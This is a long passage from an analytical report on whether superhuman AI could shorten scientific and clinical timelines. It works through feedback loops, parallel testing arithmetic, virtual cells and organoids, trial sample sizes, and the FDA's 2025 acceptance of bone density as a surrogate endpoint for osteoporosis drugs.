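AI systems have produced new results much faster in mathematics than in biology. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The number of correct new theorems may therefore be lower than 722. A Lean proof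 also doesn't establish that a theorem is interesting, or that its formal statement is what mathematicians had in mind.

Even so, the difference from biology is large, and the length of the feedback loop may be one reason. If a computer takes a minute to check a proof, an AI could make and check about 40,000 attempts, one after another, while Novo Nordisk's chemists complete one of their four-week rounds. It would learn which step had failed each time. A failed drug trial takes years and often leaves researchers unsure what went wrong.

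AlphaFold also had fast feedback. Protein structures are slow to measure, but researchers had already measured a great many by the time DeepMind trained the program, so a computer could check a prediction against the right answer almost immediately. In GPT-5's work on molecular cloning, feedback took days. AI has done least where an answer depends on what happens in patients over months or years.

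Mathematics differs from biology in more than its fast feedback. Mathematicians need no cells or patients, and their problems usually have precise answers. AI companies have also put great effort into mathematics, partly because it is easy to score. We can't separate these causes by comparing the two fields, or estimate from a handful of examples how much faster biology would progress if its feedback improved.

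*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that quick experiments aren't enough. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers on machine learning. Machine learning experiments usually run on computers, so the agents didn't have to wait for living things to grow. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with a different model had much the same outcome.

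Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and the original authors may have had their own ideas about what a good answer looked like. But the cases fit a broader pattern, in which a computer can check a proof or test whether a program runs, while judging whether open-ended research answers its question still takes an expert. An AI that invents laboratory methods would need both kinds of feedback, as well as the judgement to choose an odd finding worth pursuing, as Mojica did.

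Defenders of the argument can fairly say that none of these systems meets Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Most of them analysed data that people had already collected, or suggested changes for people to test. The results in mathematics make it harder to claim that AI can only repeat what people already know, but they don't show whether a more capable system would invent better laboratory methods. Such a system might build a database for disease comparable to the Protein Data Bank for protein shapes, though it would first have to make measurements that nobody has made.

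## Whether better thinking can replace slow experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks no amount of intelligence can remove the need for such measurements. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that someone smart enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it.

Kelly was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and within days has the parts for a tiny machine that can build better machines. He asked what would really happen the day after such an AI appeared, and answered, "not much." AlphaFold has since made the protein-folding step look less far-fetched, though it was trained on decades of measurements.

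His reason is that the scientific literature doesn't contain the answers. Nobody could find out how cells age by reading every paper ever published, because researchers haven't yet done the experiments that would show which explanation is right. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. His other example, which Amodei later used, is of physicists who can learn nothing new without a collider, however clever they are. A simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but somebody would have to check it against real cells, which would be no faster than before.

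Kelly expects a superhuman AI to speed up science, he hopes by a lot, and to ask questions no human would ask. He and Amodei both reject the idea that discovery would be instant, but they could still disagree about how much of the waiting is avoidable.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that fast thinkers sometimes have to wait. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they describe a three-hour grocery trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes an hour and 12 minutes. They think experiments would hold an AI back less than this comparison suggests, because a good thinker can also change which experiments are necessary.

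### Getting more out of old data

Sometimes nobody needs to run a new test because earlier observations already contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They say eight years passed before anyone tested it on new data, by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919 to see how far the sun bent their light. But the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, so they argue that careful thinkers could tell it was correct before the eclipse.

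Einstein first predicted the bending of light in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, but his figure was half the correct size. He published the correct theory in November 1915, according to Michigan State University's *Gravitation bending of light*, three and a half years before the eclipse. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich had led an expedition to the Crimea to measure the bending in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. He would have been testing the wrong prediction, according to Physics Today's *Albert Einstein to George Ellery Hale*. Clouds spoiled the view for other expeditions, according to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein's *Introduction to Volume 9*.

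This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because Einstein corrected his figure without any measurement from an eclipse. But he held a wrong prediction for four years, and good photographs in 1914 could have exposed the error. The astronomers behind the 1919 expedition did not think they had settled the matter. They went to great lengths to repeat the measurement in 1922, according to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*.

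Yudkowsky once made the stronger claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. The blogger titotal examines this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of that post objects that Newton's law is far shorter and easier to calculate with. Even if Yudkowsky is right, thinking of a theory doesn't show that it is true. A superhuman AI might list a hundred possible causes of Alzheimer's disease, including the real one, and still have to find out which one was real.

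Physics also suits this kind of reasoning unusually well, because a few equations cover many cases. Transformer points out that meteorologists can describe the atmosphere with equations, but nobody knows the equivalent rules for the body or can even list everything it contains. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, Niko McCarty describes mice in which scientists deleted a gene called Akt1. About 40% of them died soon after birth, while the rest seemed entirely normal. Other proteins can often compensate for a missing one, so the effect of a change is hard to predict.

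*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often need less information than they expect. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels. But they could do this because they already knew what he looked like. A biologist with a few measurements of a poorly understood disease has no comparable knowledge to help interpret them.

Old medical data also have gaps that cleverness can't fill. Transformer describes records kept in paper notebooks and on floppy disks, often without variables that later turned out to matter. A tumour sample shows some of the tumour's cells at one moment. Measuring what is in a cell kills it, so the sample can't show how those cells would have changed. An AI might guess, but someone would have to take more samples to check the guess.

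Old data surely contain overlooked answers, as Mojica's search of the virus databases showed. An AI that could read everything might find many more. This reply to Kelly works best when somebody has already measured the right thing, even if for another purpose.

### Faster tests and equipment

An AI could also look for a quicker test that is about as reliable, or build equipment that does the experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, an AI could order one bacterium with the genes to make them all. It could also design bacteria that respond to radio signals, so it wouldn't have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. These ideas are speculative, but Yudkowsky and Soares also give a historical example, the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA. The project was supposed to take 15 years and cost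 $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment.

This is a good example of people noticing a bottleneck and removing it. But the project still took about 13 years, because the better methods weren't available at the start. Reading DNA was also easier to speed up than most research on disease. Machines could read different pieces at the same time, nobody had to wait for a person to fall ill, and the researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like.

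Understanding the sequence has been much slower. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, but McCarty writes that biologists still often can't predict which genes to edit to make a cell do what they want. Since the project, they have learned that the way DNA folds inside a cell also affects what genes do. The project sped up the collection of one kind of data, but biologists needed later experiments to work out what the data meant.

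Plenty of laboratory work could still be faster. Cloning DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, partly because researchers copy the DNA inside *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides every 9.4 minutes. McCarty estimates that faster-growing bacteria, or a way to clone without living cells, could save a day or two. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* notes that one-step cloning methods have replaced multi-step ones over the past 15 years, even though cloning already seemed a solved problem. An AI could probably find more such improvements, and GPT-5's cloning procedure is an early example.

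Researchers use *E. coli* here to copy DNA, so they can replace it with anything that copies DNA faster. They have less freedom to replace something slow when it is what they want to study. Human cells divide about once a day, and cells engineered to divide every hour might no longer respond to a drug as a patient's cells do. *Think Twice* proposes artificial chemical networks that imitate the processes in a cell at higher speed. Researchers would first have to compare these networks with real cells, as Kelly said of simulations.

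Robots might shorten the hands-on work between an experiment's waiting periods. Semafor described in July 2026 how humanoid robots could one day handle mice and slice tissue, letting laboratories run around the clock. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with relying on people. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology because researchers constantly make small decisions based on faint signals.

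McCarty quotes a laboratory head whose team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was making a project fail. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film. A superhuman intelligence with good enough cameras might notice it on the first day. But it couldn't make a monkey age faster, and Kimmel says there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long primates live.

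### Running many tests at once

When a test can't be made faster, researchers can sometimes run fewer of them. Suppose they have 1,024 candidate molecules, exactly one of which works, and every test in animals takes four months. They could mix half of the candidates together and give the mixture to a group of animals. If the animals improve, the working molecule is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Each round halves the number of candidates, so researchers can find the right one in ten rounds, which take 40 months.

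A better plan takes four months. The researchers number the candidates from 0 to 1,023 and write each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. Then they make ten mixtures. The first contains every candidate whose first digit is 1, the second contains every candidate whose second digit is 1, and so on. They test all ten mixtures at the same time on separate groups of animals.

The results give the number of the working molecule in binary. With eight candidates, three mixtures are enough. If the first and third mixtures work and the second doesn't, the number is 101, or 5 in decimal.

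Both plans use ten tests, but the second saves 36 months of waiting. With yes-or-no results, no plan can guarantee success in fewer than ten tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results, too few to tell 1,024 candidates apart. An AI could still need fewer if it could already rule out some candidates, or if each test gave more than a yes or no. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest combining many complicated tests into one and letting the AI untangle the results. This makes sense if the extra analysis takes much less time than waiting for more tests.

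But the four-month plan is reliable only if exactly one candidate works. If none works, none of the mixtures will either, and the researchers will read the result as 0 and choose candidate 0. They can avoid this by adding an eleventh mixture that contains every candidate. Two working candidates are harder to deal with. In the example with eight, if candidates 1 (001) and 4 (100) both work, the first and third mixtures will work, and the researchers will again choose candidate 5 (101), which does nothing.

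Any of the 512 molecules in each mixture may also poison the animals or block the one that works. The researchers might have to use such a small dose of each that even the right one has no visible effect.

Tests can also give wrong answers. If each test is right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. But the researchers could run five copies of each test and use the majority result, which would raise the chance that all ten answers are right to about 92% if the errors are independent. This requires 50 tests instead of ten, but still takes only four months.

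Yudkowsky and Soares suggest running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. This can help, but not if all the tests are wrong for the same reason. If a drug for osteoporosis works in rats but not in women, repeating the rat test 50 times will only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Researchers often don't need the mixtures for tests in cells. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds separately at the same time, using 23 nanolitres of each, so all 1,024 candidates would fit in one run. Researchers couldn't use the mixtures in patients, because nobody would give a person 512 untested drugs, so they would have to run and pay for separate trials. One speaker in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, who works on machine learning close to the clinical stage, says drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas, but testing each one is enormously expensive.

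Parallel testing also requires a list of candidates at the start, but researchers often don't know what to test next until they have seen the last result. The developers of CAR-T therapy, for example, couldn't ask why their cells disappeared until they had seen it happen. Amodei likewise argues that because many experiments have to build on earlier ones, a large project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum length that greater intelligence can't reduce. If a project needs three four-month rounds of experiments, each dependent on the last, it takes at least a year even with a million copies of the AI.

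Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds of experiments in which each round depends on the last, but perhaps not to one. Jake Feala's *The closed-loop manifesto* describes how Generate Biomedicines developed GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. In each of several rounds, an AI model proposed a batch of antibodies, the laboratory measured them, and the company retrained the model on the results. Feala thinks no AI could have predicted the final molecule's properties without those rounds.

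He concludes that fast feedback matters more than understanding. If he is right, an AI could find good drugs without knowing all the rules of biology, as long as the disease has a quick, accurate test. The prospects are worse for diseases where the only reliable feedback comes from patients.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI could skip some tests by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They say GPS satellites, for example, had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Doctors already do something a little like this when they combine drugs. Feala mentions Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis treatment that contains three. But engineers can ignore a clock that turns out to be wrong, whereas a patient who takes ten drugs may get the side effects of all ten.

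### A stand-in 100 times faster than a trial

A simulation or lab-grown organ that could stand in for patients, which the first commenter in the Asimov Press thread hoped for, would be better than any of these. If it were 100 times faster than a clinical trial, it would give the result of a three-year trial in 11 days. Researchers could improve a drug over ten rounds in less than four months and then run one real trial.

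It would be hard to know that results from a stand-in for patients were 99% certain to carry over to people. The obvious way to check is to take drugs that passed in the stand-in, test them in patients, and count how many work. If the true success rate were 99%, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at 299. So researchers need 299 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is at least 99%. If one drug fails, they need 473 drugs in total.

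The FDA approves an average of 38 novel drugs a year, so 299 is nearly eight years of approvals for all diseases. Even if an artificial bone perfectly predicted the effects of osteoporosis drugs, that wouldn't show whether an artificial brain could do the same for Alzheimer's drugs, so each might need its own track record. Each trial would also have to run at its normal speed.

A less reliable stand-in would be much easier to check and almost as useful for finding drugs. The table shows, for various success rates, how many successes in a row would give 95% confidence in that rate and how many drugs would have to enter trials, on average, for each one that works.

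| Share of passed drugs that work in patients | Successes in a row needed | Drugs tried in patients per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 29 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 59 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 299 | 1.01 |

Companies now try about ten drugs in people for each success. With a stand-in that was right half the time, they would try about two. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 99% would only reduce that to about one, so the commenter's argument for *more* drugs doesn't depend on accuracy close to 99%. The last few percentage points matter mainly for the other part of the argument, that trials could be shorter. They matter there because regulators would want strong evidence before they accepted less testing in people.

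A defender could reply that researchers can check the stand-in against past trials instead of waiting for 299 new ones. Companies have already tested thousands of drugs in people, so researchers could run those drugs through the stand-in and see whether it gives the known results. That might take only weeks, and it would expose a bad stand-in.

A good score would be harder to interpret. If an AI had read the trial reports before building the simulation, the simulation might reproduce the reported results without being able to predict new ones. People could also keep adjusting a grown organ until it matched those results. The fairest test would use only trials that finished after the simulation or organ was complete, and there would be far fewer of those.

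Old drugs may also be a poor guide to new ones, because most past trials were of targets that earlier trials had already tested. Researchers would learn least from those trials about a completely new kind of treatment, which is what the commenter hopes a superhuman AI would propose. For a disease that no drug has ever treated well, they could learn that the stand-in rejects useless drugs, but not that it would identify a good one, because there are no past successes to test it on.

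Another reply is that understanding can replace counting. *Think Twice* points out that engineers can design a large bridge by calculating from known laws, without building 299 others first. If an AI understood a disease that well, a few checks might be enough. This is a reasonable hope where human evidence already shows how a drug would work, as evidence about the PCSK9 gene does for cholesterol. Nobody yet understands most common diseases that well, and an AI would have to show that it did by making predictions that came true. A treatment can look convincing beforehand and still disappoint in patients, as the first CAR-T cells did.

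Regulators are unlikely to accept simulations in place of trials soon. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that for the FDA, a model's prediction, however sophisticated, isn't evidence that a drug will help patients. But it also argues that the agency can't force every AI-generated drug through an old procedure, and recommends checking whether a model is credible for the particular decision it supports. Regulators might trust a simulation to choose a dose long before they let one replace a Phase III trial.

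### Organoids and virtual cells

Organoids are a real but much simpler version of the commenter's grown organs. Researchers grow these small pieces of tissue from human cells so that they have some of the structure of an organ. Because the cells are human, organoids avoid some of the differences between rats and people. The cells can even come from the patient who needs treatment. Robots can also run experiments on hundreds of tissue samples in parallel, according to Transformer.

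In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirements for antibody drugs and some other medicines, and to rely more on computer models, organoids and other tests based on human biology. Companies had no reason to develop better alternatives to animal tests while regulators expected animal data anyway, and the plan gives them one. But a change in which evidence the FDA accepts doesn't show that the new tests predict results in patients better than animal tests do. The plan also mainly concerns safety tests before the first human trial, so most of the seven to ten years of human testing would remain.

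An organoid also leaves out most of the body. Transformer reports that a breast tumour sends signals through the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer before any cells have spread, and breast tissue in a dish has no other organs to receive those signals. A bone organoid might show whether the osteoporosis tablet slows bone loss. But fractures also depend on how often a woman falls, as Teslo notes, so even a perfect copy of her bone couldn't predict them all.

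Researchers are also working on accurate simulations, the commenter's other example. A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a new drug or a switched-off gene. The prediction is usually a list of which genes will become more or less active. McCarty counts more than a hundred scientists working on such models, and says he dreams of seeing an accurate one before he dies.

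The results so far are mixed, and researchers disagree about how to score them. One very simple method always predicts the average response to all the changes in the data, whichever gene was switched off. *VCBench* (2026) notes that this method, or a simple linear model, can match or beat much more complex models in some settings. The complex models can do better on other measures, which focus on the effects specific to each change. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites papers on both sides. According to the title of one, deep learning does "not yet outperform simple linear baselines".

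The choice of measure matters because cells respond to many different changes in partly similar ways. A model that learns the common response will look accurate overall but may still be wrong about which genes a particular drug affects, which is what someone choosing between two drugs needs to know.

*VCWorld* (2025) reports an even worse result for STATE, which it describes as the best existing model for predicting responses to drugs. On two-choice questions about five human cell lines, STATE was right between 9% and 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test comes from a team with a competing model, and the lowest score is suspicious because reversing the answers would make 91% of them right. Part of the problem may be how the team turned STATE's predictions into answers. Still, an older model called scVI scored between 48% and 68% on the same questions, which is far below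 99%.

Drug developers also need a model to handle situations unlike its training data. Much of that data comes from switching genes off, whereas most drugs are chemicals, and patients often take several at once. *PertReason* (2026) tests whether models can generalize from genetic changes to chemical ones and from single changes to combinations, and whether they can explain the result correctly. It reports failures that earlier tests often missed, but it also reports that training a model to reason about mechanisms narrowed the gaps in performance.

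These models may improve quickly, and none of them is a superhuman scientist. A smarter system might choose better experiments to learn from, which would help because, as Feala points out, current datasets are mostly snapshots of one part of the cell. But even a perfect virtual cell would predict only what happens in a cell, so researchers would still have to find out how billions of cells in several organs respond together over years, and then check the answer in people.

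### Why better models need patients

Teslo writes that most AI systems for drug development learn from cells in dishes and from animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict trial results with near certainty, an AI would need a great deal of detailed human data, and "such data can only come from trials in people". Teslo therefore thinks that better models require more trials, and that progress can go no faster than those trials do. Transformer describes the same problem with early signs of benefit, which an AI could help identify, but only from human data.

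Teslo's claim is a little too strong. The genetic evidence that Minikel and colleagues used came largely from people who had never been in a drug trial. Hospitals also collect scans, blood tests and tissue from surgery. An AI could learn a lot about disease from all these data without waiting for a trial. But the data can't show how people will respond to a kind of drug that nobody has taken, which is the kind superhuman intelligence is supposed to discover.

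Progress is also possible despite the circle, because each trial can improve the model that chooses the next drug. A superhuman intelligence could learn more from each trial by deciding what to measure, as Carl June's group did with a handful of patients. It could also compare hundreds of small trials at once. Its speed would be limited by how many times it had to wait for one set of results before planning the next trials. If each round took about 17 months, the average time from the start of Phase I to the start of Phase II, it could complete only seven rounds in ten years.

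## How long clinical trials take when the drug is good

Those 17 months are an average for drugs that mostly fail, and in *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei expects very good drugs to get through trials much faster. He accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down, but he thinks much of the delay comes from evaluating drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, he writes, adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure both. A drug with a large, obvious benefit would need less testing and win approval more easily. He estimates about a year from start to finish, with many drugs in testing at once.

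Amodei returned to the subject twice in 2026. In February, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Patel then said, "suppose it takes a year". Teslo's essay attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, although it is Patel who says it in the published transcript. This hardly affects the dispute, because Amodei had given the same figure in 2024. Later in the interview, Amodei predicted that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them.

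Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that candidates often don't work and often aren't safe. He argued that drugs with larger effects would allow smaller, cheaper trials. AI might also replace some steps, such as testing for toxicity in several animal species or trying a wide range of doses in patients.

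### The COVID vaccines

Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken two. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that December and fully approved it in January 2022.

Moderna's COVID vaccine worked extremely well, but its main trial enrolled about 30,000 people, half of whom got a placebo. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. Only about one in 80 people on placebo had fallen ill by then, so Moderna needed a very large group to collect enough cases quickly. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken roughly ten times as long to record as many cases.

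Several other things saved time with the Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists had already studied mRNA and related coronaviruses for years, so they knew which viral protein to target. Governments paid for doses and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which let companies overlap the trial phases and start manufacturing early. Many people volunteered for the trials, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived. A company testing an osteoporosis tablet couldn't count on any of these advantages, even if the tablet were excellent.

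If Amodei's two months start with the first injection, they would have ended in May 2020, when Moderna had antibody measurements from a few dozen volunteers and no evidence that the vaccine protected anyone. To approve the vaccine then, the FDA would have had to treat antibodies as a surrogate endpoint. In this case that would have been the right decision and saved many lives, but nobody could have been sure of it at the time.

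### How many patients a good drug needs

Amodei is right that larger effects allow smaller trials. Suppose researchers divide patients into two equal groups, give one the drug and the other a placebo, and compare the average result, such as a pain score. The standardised effect, *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation among patients. The number of patients each group needs is approximately:

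*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*², or about 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 means that a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to have an effect. The 0.84 gives a drug with an effect of size *d* an 80% chance of showing it, which statisticians call 80% power. The last column of the table assumes that the trial recruits 50 patients a month.

| Standardised effect | Patients per group | Patients in total | Months to recruit |
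|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 1 |

A drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients in its trial, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Raising the effect from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts recruitment from 16 months to 1. But patients still have to take the drug for as long as it needs to work. If that is a year, the whole trial shrinks from 28 months to 13.

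Researchers can also stop a trial early if a planned interim check shows an overwhelming benefit. Teslo acknowledges this, and that drugs this effective may qualify for faster review, but doesn't consider it a general solution to long development times.

Companies often test very effective drugs on far more patients than this arithmetic requires. For example, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib did so much better than a placebo that roughly ten patients per group would have been enough to show the difference, but Takeda enrolled 1,801 in its two Phase III trials. Safety testing and comparison with an older pill can explain a good part of that number.

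CAR-T therapy is closer to what Amodei has in mind. It worked so well against childhood leukaemia that the FDA approved it based on a Phase II trial. Approval still came only in 2017, four years after June's laboratory reported its results in the first two children. According to Teslo, the investigators used the Phase II trial to turn an experimental treatment into a standard procedure and to scale up the manufacture of the cells.

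### Rare and late harms

Even when a drug works well, researchers must treat many patients to detect its rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* treated patients is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. Researchers must therefore treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If they treated only the 25 patients needed to show that a drug with an effect of 0.8 works, the chance would be 2.5%.

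Adding patients to a one-year trial won't reveal a harm that takes three years to develop. For drugs used long-term to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening, the international guideline ICH E1 recommends giving the drug to about 1,500 people before approval, at least 100 of them for a full year. That makes a year the practical minimum for such drugs, even if their benefit is obvious within weeks. Even with 1,500 people, there would be a 22% chance of missing a harm that affects one in 1,000.

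How much this matters depends on the disease. Before CAR-T, most children with relapsed leukaemia died, so their parents could reasonably accept an unknown risk of rare harm. A woman with osteoporosis may feel well and can already choose among several older drugs, so she has less reason to accept that risk. Amodei's one-year estimate is therefore most plausible for deadly diseases with no good treatment.

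Regulators could also approve a drug early and keep monitoring it for harm. The Petrie-Flom Center wants monitoring after approval in any case, because some problems appear only once patients outside trials take a drug. Late harms would take just as long to appear, but in the meantime patients would have the drug's benefits, along with its risks.

### Teslo's reply

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of succeeding in its trial with how long the trial takes. AI may raise the chance of success by designing better drugs, but hospitals still have to recruit patients, and patients' bodies still need time to respond. She thinks the trial's length is largely independent of how confident anyone is in the drug.

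This is a good answer to Patel's remark that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. A company could be certain that its drug prevents a fifth of fractures and still need a huge trial to prove it. But Amodei's 2024 argument was about the size of the benefit. A trial needs fewer patients when the benefit is larger, and in osteoporosis the reduction can be very large.

If 3% of women on placebo break a hip within three years, a trial with 80% power would need about 11,500 women per group to test a drug that prevents a fifth of these fractures, 1,500 for one that prevents half, and 350 for one that prevents nine-tenths. If fractures occur at a steady 1% a year and the drug that prevents nine-tenths works from the first day, researchers could show its benefit in one year with about 1,050 women per group. So a good enough bone drug could pass the efficacy part of its trial within Amodei's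 year.

A trial needs more patients if doctors already have a decent drug. Suppose the comparison group takes an older medicine that halves the number of fractures, and the new one halves it again. The researchers would need about 3,100 women per group, twice as many as the older drug needed against placebo. Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, pointed out in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making new ones harder to test in this way.

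### The osteoporosis case

Osteoporosis is Teslo's main evidence that better drug candidates don't guarantee more medicines. She credits the rat model for osteoporosis drugs' 83.7% success rate in Phase III, compared with 57.8% for all drugs. But the trials enroll 10,000 to 16,000 patients, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. She concludes that companies stay away because proving a benefit costs too much.

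Teslo gives no source for her 83.7% success rate, but it is close to an 83% benchmark from the data company GlobalData, which the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology reports. That benchmark measures how many drugs move from Phase III to an application for approval. GlobalData also estimates that only 62.5% of osteoporosis drugs at the application stage win approval, according to another Pharmaceutical Technology article. Multiplying the two rates gives about a 52% chance of getting from Phase III to the market, compared with about 51% for all diseases using Citeline's rates. The databases count differently, so osteoporosis drugs may still have an advantage, but it may be much smaller than Teslo's comparison suggests.

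The rat studies may also explain only part of the success in Phase III, because companies can measure bone density in Phase II and drop the drugs that don't improve it.

Teslo's figures for size, time and cost also appear in the Institute for Progress case study *Proxy Praxis*, but she wrote that too, so it isn't an independent check. Individual trials roughly support her figures. Merck enrolled more than 16,000 women to test odanacatib, and romosozumab, approved in 2019, had just over 11,000 participants across its two main trials. The FDA (2025) says fracture trials can take two to five years. Teslo's range seems to describe the larger trials better than the typical one. Her count of two late-stage candidates may be too high, since the Institute for Progress lists one of the two most advanced drugs as still in Phase II.

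Evidence from cancer supports Teslo's claim that long trials discourage investment. She cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA accepts quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where it does so in about half. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would increase investment by 7 to 23%, partly because the company could sell it for longer under patent.

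The shortage of osteoporosis drugs is probably due to weak demand as well as trial costs. Fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive any drug for osteoporosis, according to the Institute for Progress. Few have taken romosozumab, because it is expensive, requires injections and comes with a warning about heart risks. An investor might therefore hesitate to pay for another osteoporosis drug even if the trial were cheap.

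Odanacatib is the hardest case for Amodei's argument. The tablet blocked an enzyme that cells use to dissolve bone, much like the imagined tablet at the start of this report. It met its goals for preventing fractures, but a later safety analysis found more strokes among the women who took it. Merck abandoned the drug after 12 years and about $1.6 billion in today's money.

A much smaller trial would probably have missed the strokes. Suppose, to use invented rates, that 1% of women on placebo have a stroke during the trial and the drug raises this to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 7,700 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is close to the size of the groups in Merck's trial. If a million women took such a drug, it would cause 5,000 extra strokes. A superhuman intelligence could have saved Merck a great deal by predicting the strokes, but making the drug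 better at preventing fractures wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Measuring bone density instead

New surrogate endpoints are a method that could shorten the trial itself, and many surrogates are already in use. The FDA approves blood pressure drugs because they lower blood pressure, without asking each company to show that its drug prevents strokes. For diabetes drugs, it accepts HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The bone researcher Sundeep Khosla says in Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) that osteoporosis became the exception because of fluoride.

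Fluoride treatment made bones denser, but in a major trial it didn't reduce fractures. Researchers later worked out that fluoride changes the mineral in bone in a way that also makes the bone more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large fracture trials.

In 2013, Bouxsein and an international group of academics started a project called SABRE to find out whether bone density could reliably predict a drug's effect on fractures after all. They pooled data on more than 150,000 people from 50 randomised trials and compared how much each drug had raised bone density with how much it had reduced fractures. If drugs that raise density more also prevent more fractures, a company can use density to predict the result of a fracture trial.

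The researchers measured the strength of this relationship with R², the square of the correlation. For both spine fractures and fractures elsewhere, at least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65. Blood pressure, a surrogate that regulators have accepted for decades, has an R² of only 0.58 for predicting strokes. The relationship between bone density and hip fractures, which are rarer, was weaker. The researchers calculated that a drug would have to raise hip density by at least 3.18% for them to predict a significant reduction in hip fractures.

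The FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate in December 2025, 12 years after SABRE began. SABRE ran no new experiments in that time, because doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it. The group spent about five years finding the data and negotiating with the companies that owned them. Some datasets had changed hands several times through mergers and licences. SABRE sent its first formal letter to the FDA in 2018, and the agency accepted its full plan in 2022. In March 2024, the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR, 2024) announced that the FDA would rule within ten months, but the agency took 21 months.

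An AI could have done the statistical analysis in a day, and traced the datasets and drafted the contracts faster than a few professors with other jobs. But the companies would still have had to agree to share their data, and the FDA would still have had to reach a decision. More money might have helped as much as more intelligence. SABRE had about $2 million for the whole project, less than half a percent of the cost of one large fracture trial.

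The Institute for Progress estimates that trials using bone density will need 500 to 1,000 patients, last less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. Eighteen months looks too low, because the measure the FDA accepted is the change in hip density after 24 months. A company that relies on it must follow each woman for two years, as long as the quickest fracture trials take, so the main savings will be in patients and money. Cheaper trials could bring more companies into the field, as happened with blood cancers, even if each drug takes almost as long as before.

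Smaller trials also provide less information about safety. At the invented stroke rates above, 500 women taking a drug like odanacatib would have seven or eight strokes instead of the five expected without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### When a surrogate misleads

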